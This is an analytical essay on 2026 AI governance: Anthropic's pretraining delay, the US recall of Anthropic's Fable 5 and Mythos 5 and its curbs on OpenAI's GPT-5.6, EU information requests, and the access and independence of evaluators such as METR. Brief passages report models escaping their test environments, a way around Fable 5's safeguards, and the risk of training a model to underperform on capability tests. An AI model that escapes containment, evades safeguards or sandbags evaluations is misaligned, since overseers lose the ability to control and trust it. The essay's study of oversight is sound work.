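On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay that announced several separate measures. One was a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. Anthropic had not yet begun pretraining that model. Some news reports merged the measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly described a six-week delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model.

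| Measure | What Anthropic announced | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | A start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late | When Anthropic is satisfied with its security and safety |
| General release of some new models | A hold on models it has already trained | When its filters against misuse are good enough |
| Use of new models in capabilities research | A wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" | After 14 days |

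In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the 14-day wait is an experiment. The wait applies to research that aims to make future models more capable, but Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the two weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

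Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pretraining delay. This matters because a delay that follows a scandal, as OpenAI's did, is weaker evidence of care. But Anthropic had scandals of its own. According to NDTV, it said in its prospectus that four models had escaped their testing environments and reached real computer systems, and that it had suspended some cybersecurity evaluations as a result. Anthropic may well have delayed pretraining for other reasons, but only people inside the company know how much the incidents influenced the decision.

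### What Anthropic had already told investors

The prospectus, filed on 26 October, also disclosed, among the risks to Anthropic's business, that the company had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect the model's weights and its intellectual property from theft. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

Tech Trenches assumes that this was the delay Amodei announced in November. It probably was, since both involve the pretraining of a new model and "more than a month" is compatible with "at least six weeks". But the prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason, while Amodei also mentioned improving the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. If the delays are the same, the most widely reported news of 30 November was already five weeks old.

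The earlier disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. The disclosure is weaker evidence of good motives. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, explained before the filing that risk disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Anthropic therefore had a reason to disclose anything that might later hurt its revenue, whatever the cause.

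### The case for believing Anthropic

The strongest argument for Anthropic is the lead time it gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that rate, six weeks of lost work would equal about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. This is an upper estimate, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while pretraining is delayed.

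Anthropic also reassigned technical staff, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already transferred dozens of employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The second group is only about 2 per cent of the company, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. But senior researchers are hard to replace, and while they work on security they aren't making models more capable.

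In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader thought that if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would expose it. Another thought that a fake pause would throw away the company's reputation for very little gain. On this view, Amodei made it harder for himself to back out of the delay by announcing it so publicly. The argument is reasonable for a complete fabrication, which hundreds of employees would notice. It is much less convincing for an exaggeration, because few employees may know whether the original date was early November or whether the project would have slipped anyway.

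The decision also went further than some observers had expected. thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

### The case against

The critics' most important point, made by Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, but an outsider who doesn't know the targets can't tell whether Anthropic has met them.

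An ordinary schedule might also look like a pause. Another commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next weeks refining them, as it would have anyway. If so, the chips would stay in use throughout and the company would lose almost nothing. The only answer to this on StanislavKrym's post was the hope that a whistleblower would come forward.

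Critics can also point to releases that Anthropic did not delay. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It delayed a model that customers had never heard of and launches whose planned dates it had not published. Critics can make a similar complaint about the 14-day wait, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about anyone logging which projects use a new model during the two weeks.

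Tech Trenches' weakest argument is about timing. Tech Trenches lists warnings by Amodei and his colleagues since 2019 and observes that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. But a large AI company has so many launches and financing events that the timing means little. If they occurred every four weeks, any date would fall within two weeks of one.

Much of the disagreement comes from what people already believed about the company. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on 18 November that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement's supporters included two Nobel laureates. Critics complained, among other things, that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safety measures were inadequate. Someone who already distrusted Anthropic for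 such reasons could give Amodei's announcement its proper weight and still trust the company much less than an admirer would.

### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, closing at $106.45. Tech Trenches takes an early part of this rise as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a loss, but admits it cannot say how much of the rise the essay caused.

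Another obvious cause was that Anthropic joined a group of widely followed share indexes, run by MSCI, at the close of trading that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Funds that track an index must buy the shares of any company that joins it. The price had also been volatile. According to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), it started at $111.50 on 19 November, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $123.20 in early December. By the last close before the essay, it had already risen 24 per cent from its low. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about a pretraining delay, so the news should have had little effect on their earnings forecasts.

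It would matter a great deal if the essay had caused even part of the rise. At the flotation price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a rise of $14.57 a share added about $260 billion. A tenth of that is $26 billion. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi's post on the prospectus, or just under $8 billion in six weeks. If investors reward announcements of delay on anything like this scale, even a careless company would want to make them. One day's price change with several causes can't show whether investors do. Someone would have to compare how share prices moved after many such announcements, by several companies, with how similar shares moved on the same days.

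### Which measures could a careless company have afforded?

The six-week pretraining delay says less about Anthropic's concern for public safety than its length suggests, because part of its purpose was to prevent theft of the weights. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and a company with no interest in public safety would also accept a delay to protect them. Only the time spent on alignment distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, and Anthropic has not said how much of the six weeks that was.

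The hold on general release probably costs more per week, because a trained model earns nothing from customers who can't use it. A careless company with a popular product would find this painful. But in the essay, Anthropic did not name the models or say when it had planned to launch them, so outsiders can't estimate the loss. They also can't rule out that the models were disappointing.

A company that kept a promise to wait 14 days would lose two weeks of help from each leading model, a large loss if AI is speeding up research as much as METR thinks. But a careless company could make the same promise and break it unnoticed, so the promise doesn't show outsiders which companies are careful until one of them can check the logs.

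The staff transfers are the best evidence of the four. They take people away from the work that keeps Anthropic ahead, and so many employees know about them that the company couldn't easily fake them. But Anthropic could move the same people back in February without telling anyone.

An outsider could judge all this much better with a few internal records. The most useful would be the training plan from before the decision, including its dates, and a log of how Anthropic used its chips between November and January. If Anthropic was using them at full capacity to refine other products, the pause was probably part of the normal schedule. If it left chips idle or gave them to safety research, it accepted a loss. To judge the 14-day wait, an outsider could check the list of projects that used each new model in its first two weeks. An embedded evaluator could inspect these documents without revealing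 trade secrets to the public.

Anthropic could also publish a list of the security and alignment targets it has to meet before pretraining begins. The list would be convincing only if it were published before January, since a company that writes its targets after finishing the work can always say it met them.

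## When governments restrict a release, and how developers read it

Governments sometimes take part in the decision to hold back a model. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models. Both companies then had to work out what the government was worried about and what it would do next time.

The government had just announced a gentler approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order's section on new models stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

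### From the launch to the end of the controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company, quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the government had approved the release.

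At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, so officials also had to guess at Anthropic's motives.

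Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company only verbally about a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which it considered minor, and it called the order a misunderstanding. But Dawn reported that the letter did give a general reason, which was Lutnick's fear that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts can be true, because the letter could identify who the government feared would use the models without explaining why it acted that week.

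On Saturday David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness and that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). In Sacks's account, Amodei refused and the administration issued the order reluctantly. Anthropic's statement from the day before does not mention such a request. In conversations with officials, Anthropic argued that the finding was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic may have thought it was correcting an error while the officials thought it was refusing to cooperate.

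On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but the talks ended without a settlement, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Three days later four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade it to restore access.

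On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

### What Anthropic agreed to, and what stayed undisclosed

Lutnick's last letter listed three commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

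Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power to help with testing. It still maintained that much weaker models could reproduce everything in the report that had alarmed the government.

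The protocols are the least clear part of the agreement. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but didn't elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An outsider who doesn't know what a protocol requires can't tell whether Anthropic has followed it. The government also hasn't explained what technical finding justified the order, or what result would have been enough for it to lift the order sooner.

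Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Pressed on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards it had treated as a reason to shut the model down. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall while worrying about one gap.

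Anthropic's claim of a misunderstanding is fairly convincing about the reported weakness. Other laboratories can repeat its comparison with weaker models, and a technique that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason for a recall. The claim is less convincing about the order as a whole, because Semafor reports that officials were also worried that Mythos 5 had gone to partners too closely linked to China, a concern that comparing models can't resolve.

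### OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that officials would approve access "customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Two days later OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies.

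OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA. OpenAI released the model to the public in July.

OpenAI may have agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, or it may have accepted a request that it would have accepted anyway. The dates somewhat support the second explanation. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, so the contact began before the order of 12 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also expected that it might have to stagger the release. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout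 of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls its restrictions voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

But OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer, or to allow only about 20 at first. The order to Anthropic could explain why OpenAI accepted these stricter terms. Suppose a limited preview does a developer 2 units of harm, an export order would do 6, and refusing has no other drawback. The developer does better to refuse if it thinks the chance of an order following is below one in three. If it put the chance at 5 per cent before 12 June, the expected harm from refusing would have been 0.3, well below 2. If it put the chance at 50 per cent afterwards, the expected harm would be 3 and it would do better to agree, even though the request was still voluntary on paper.

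Kessler later made the threat almost explicit. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. This is the reputation effect from the theory of repeated games, where punishing one firm persuades the next to comply. To tell whether it persuaded OpenAI in June, an outsider would need OpenAI's launch plans from before and after 12 June. If the earlier plan already limited access to a small group of approved customers, Anthropic's treatment probably made little difference.

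The government may have been learning too. Withdrawing Fable 5 after its launch disrupted customers and angered allies, and officials approached OpenAI before its model had any public users. A source told Axios that they did so because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos, not because of a tougher policy. Officials may have had the same concern in both cases and also learned from the trouble over Fable that delaying a launch is easier than reversing one.

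### The European Commission's requests for information

The European Commission started with a milder measure. In August 2026, its AI Office sent its first requests for information, which leave a model on the market while the developer answers. Each request must state its purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

In June, Anthropic lost two products within hours of receiving a letter. By early December, more than three months after the first European requests, the Commission still had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's attacks.

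| | US order to Anthropic | US request to OpenAI | European request for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given to the developer | Risk of foreign military use, with a weakness described verbally | Security, while agencies designed a testing process | Legal basis and purpose, in writing |
| Effect on the model | Offline for everyone | About 20 customers at first | None |
| Consequence of refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None announced | A fine |

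An overseer can send a request for information on much weaker evidence than it would need for a recall, because a mistaken request wastes some of the developer's time, while a mistaken recall takes a product away from everyone who uses it. But a request does nothing to stop a dangerous model while the developer prepares its answer. If officials had been right that a hostile army was about to exploit Fable 5, a questionnaire with a deadline would have been useless. The Commission has stronger powers for urgent cases, so its choice of the mildest measure suggests that it did not see the summer's attacks as an immediate danger, or that it was unsure of its legal ground.

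An overseer can also state its purpose without stating a standard. A developer that receives questions about how it isolates its models during tests learns that the Commission cares about isolation, but not how much isolation would satisfy it. The developer can still use the questions as a hint and act before any ruling. Other developers learn less, because the AI Office did not name the recipients of its first requests. In the American case, rivals learned much of what they know from letters that journalists had seen.

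### What a developer learns from an unclear order

The order of 12 June was unexpected, because both the executive order and the government's part in testing Fable 5 had suggested that the government would not restrict the release. Anthropic therefore had little basis for a belief about what such a move would mean (an off-path belief). It complied at once, publicly disputed the grounds and asked for talks, which is close to the cautious response that suits an order that may be a mistake. Officials kept the controls in place after hearing Anthropic's objections, which makes a simple clerical error unlikely, but they could still have been relying on the same misjudged report throughout.

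Anthropic's main difficulty was that it had too many possible reasons to respond to. Each one called for a different remedy:

- If the reported weakness was the problem, Anthropic needed a better filter.
- If officials feared foreign military users, it needed to check who its customers were.
- If they objected to its partners' links with China, it needed different partners.
- If they thought Amodei had brushed them off, it needed to be more responsive, and perhaps to send someone else.

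Anthropic did several of these things. It built the filter, promised to cooperate and report misuse, and reportedly had its co-founder Tom Brown lead the negotiations in place of Amodei, according to NDTV Profit (2026). A developer that doesn't know which concession matters has to offer them all, including some that make the product worse without making it safer. An overseer might welcome this in the short run, since it gets more than it could have justified asking for.

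Unexplained orders can weaken a developer's incentive to improve safeguards for its next release. A developer has a reason to invest in safeguards only if they make an order less likely. Suppose an order would cost it 10 and better safeguards cost 2. If it believes the government would block 30 per cent of models with weak safeguards and 20 per cent of models with strong ones, better safeguards save it only 1 on average, so it won't build them. If the government explains what it acted on, and the developer concludes that the figures are 45 and 5 per cent, the same safeguards save it 4 on average and are worth building. If half of all models have strong safeguards, both sets of figures imply that the government blocks a quarter of models, but only the explained orders give the developer enough reason to improve.

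Developers may also draw unintended lessons from a restriction. Kahn (2026) collected early reactions to the order in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Some saw it as further punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had led President Trump to ban the company's models from federal agencies in February. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own warnings, arguing that a government could be expected to believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

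The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the only motive, because officials also limited a rival with similar capabilities. Hostility may still have played a part, since Anthropic got an order with penalties and OpenAI got a request. Girnus's explanation is the most worrying for oversight, because if developers decide that candid warnings lead to export controls, they will publish fewer of them and overseers will learn less.

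### When secrecy is justified

The government had one good reason to withhold its evidence from the public for a time. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer has fixed the weakness. That is no reason to withhold the details from the developer, who needs them to make the repair, but Anthropic says it had only verbal evidence from the government when it shut the models down. Anthropic also found that other developers' models could do the same things, so if the behaviour was dangerous in Fable 5, those developers may need a private warning too.

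Intelligence about foreign armies is harder to share, even with the developer, but an agency can show it to someone with the right clearance. The four House members offered to hear the Commerce Department's case in a classified meeting. If an agency refused such an offer, that would be some sign that its evidence was weak.

An overseer can also explain how serious a weakness is without describing it. Anthropic has proposed scoring each weakness on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could publish the scores, and the score at which it acts, without helping attackers much. Anthropic has an interest in how the scale is set, because it used the first point to argue against the June order, and that point would give its own case a low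 score. An independent body could set the scale instead. Even a scale that slightly favoured developers would give the next developer more guidance on how to avoid an order than the letter of 12 June did.

Secret tests are easier to defend than secret standards. Under the executive order, agencies are to measure cyber capabilities with a classified process, and may share their assessments with developers. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them and appear less capable than it is. To plan a release, developers need to know which capabilities count, what happens to a model that crosses the threshold and how to appeal, but they don't need the test questions. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan complain that the informal system of June had no published criteria or means of appeal, which let the government favour one company over another. If developers suspect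 favouritism, they will spend money on lobbying before they spend it on safeguards.

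## Outside evaluators, paid auditors and what they may publish

During the dispute over Fable 5, the US government and Anthropic both made claims about evidence that the public could not see. In such a case, an outside evaluator can study the evidence in confidence and publish its conclusion, so readers learn whether a claim is sound without seeing details that would help an attacker or a rival.

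### Access, independence and freedom to report

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is safe, and an overseer thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. The developer would make the claim either way, so hearing it doesn't change the overseer's estimate. An evaluator then checks the claim. If the evaluator confirms 90 per cent of true claims and mistakenly confirms 20 per cent of false ones, a confirmation should raise the overseer's confidence from 50 to 82 per cent.

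The evaluator needs access, independence and freedom to report to have this effect. If it reads only the documents the developer selects, it might confirm 60 per cent of false claims, and a confirmation would then raise the overseer's confidence only to 60 per cent. Similarly, if a lack of independence creates a 50 per cent chance that the evaluator confirms every claim to win its next contract, a confirmation raises confidence only to 61 per cent.

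Restrictions on reporting do a different kind of harm. Suppose the evaluator is honest and well informed, but the developer can block any report it dislikes. A published confirmation still justifies 82 per cent confidence, because the developer had no reason to block it. But the public never reads unfavourable reports and has to infer them from silence. If people know that an evaluation took place, silence should lower their confidence to 11 per cent. If only half of developers commission evaluations and outsiders don't know which, silence should lower it only to 38 per cent. As in the disclosure models, silence is bad news only when outsiders know there is something to disclose. An evaluator that can announce its work at the start therefore has some protection against a veto.

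Readers notice a missing report more easily than a deletion. If a developer can secretly cut the worst finding, readers will take the rest for the evaluator's full opinion. An evaluator that accepts *redactions*, meaning the developer's removal of non-public information, therefore needs the right to say that the report was redacted.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed recent case is METR's investigation of how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Much of the relevant evidence concerned models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

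METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its summary of that access, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists test scores for internal models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met its team frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than these two about measuring the speed-up.

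The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. METR also relied on the two researchers, and an evaluator that needs the developer's help to collect data may not notice what is missing. Without them, though, METR would probably have struggled to find what it needed in Anthropic's files.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and does not accept compensation for its evaluations, though developers give it access and tokens (free use of their models).

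METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

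Infobae also reports METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. People answer such polls quickly, and completing individual tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

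### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR disclosed both in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It wrote that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment also included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

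According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that rival developers could use to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, replied more fully on X, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

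METR's own view was that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

McCandlish's argument is plausible, since a list of the methods that had worked would be useful to any competitor. But the same list would be worth keeping secret for purely commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction served safety. A second evaluator could give them more assurance without making the redacted material public, by reading the full report and the data behind it and then announcing whether it agreed with METR. thezvi suggests that Congress ask to see the report and, if necessary, subpoena Anthropic.

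Readers can check some of METR's findings more easily than others. They can compare its estimate of the speed-up with the figure of 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Readers have much less evidence about the cause of the speed-up, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. The weakest finding is that METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR admitted that its own understanding of them had changed several times during the project.

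METR also disclosed some internal disagreement about the results, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This disclosure was useful to readers who had to rely on METR's judgement, because an estimate alone doesn't show whether the team behind it agreed.

The report is a poor test of whether Anthropic would let an evaluator publish bad news, because its conclusion could frighten some readers and attract others. METR found that the company was speeding up while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down, which was awkward for Anthropic. But Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, according to ETV Bharat, and an investor might have been delighted to read that the company was making two years of progress in one.

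### Agreeing about the risk, disagreeing about the threshold

A second document that METR published on the same day provides a better test. In August, Anthropic had released a 186-page risk report covering February to July. Anthropic rated the danger from automated AI research as low but was less sure than before, partly because its models had outgrown its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the report understated how much Anthropic was accelerating.

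Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August report that its models had not reached it. By the time they do, the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own development work.

METR stopped at "plausible" because its best estimate was 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 that spans the threshold of 2, and because the estimate describes October rather than July. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. According to Cotra, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

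Partial disagreement of this kind is evidence that an evaluator is independent. Suppose a reader thinks METR is equally likely to be independent or compliant, and expects independent evaluators to publish a serious disagreement in 60 per cent of reviews and compliant ones in 20 per cent. One such disagreement should raise the reader's confidence that METR is independent from 50 to 75 per cent. The disagreement also makes METR's agreement that the risk is low more convincing, because METR evidently did not agree with everything.

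A compliant evaluator could still add a few harmless criticisms to look independent, so a disagreement is stronger evidence of independence if the developer would have wanted to avoid it. Anthropic probably would have wanted to avoid this one, because crossing the threshold brings forward expensive security work and suggests that the company had misjudged its own progress. However, an evaluator that fears looking captured might exaggerate a disagreement, much as the honest mechanic in the bad-reputation model avoids recommending a new engine.

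METR's earlier reviews make either kind of posturing less likely. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February edition of the same section did not adequately support the section's conclusion. It found, among other faults, that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size. Anthropic had shared five passages with METR that were redacted from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic then gave METR much greater access in August, whereas a developer looking for a compliant evaluator would have chosen a different one.

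But the terms of such reviews can vary even between the same two organisations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would have used the veto against a harsher one. METR's November review doesn't show this either, because METR agreed that the risk was low.

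### Evaluators who work inside the company

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work within a developer and have access close to an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask why staff made a decision, while one who arrives just before release sees only the finished model. McCandlish noted that METR's eleven-week assessment began before the promise and was separate from it.

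Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

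Anthropic later gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to its own risk-assessment teams' access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

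METR is so far the only evaluator at the top of a three-level system. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the bottom, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's level before drawing any conclusion from what its evaluation at Anthropic leaves out.

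OpenAI has moved more cautiously. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. Both researchers worked under escort on devices that stayed on the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not reveal on their own that it had done so.

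On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because they provide only the access each evaluation needs. Unlike an employee, an assessor with access to selected files may have to ask before following a suspicion into a neighbouring project.

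| Evaluation | Access | What the developer can redact | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information, from a broad summary | No |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Yes |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Narrow categories only | Yes, and it can dispute them |
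| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Yes, with their effect on its conclusions |

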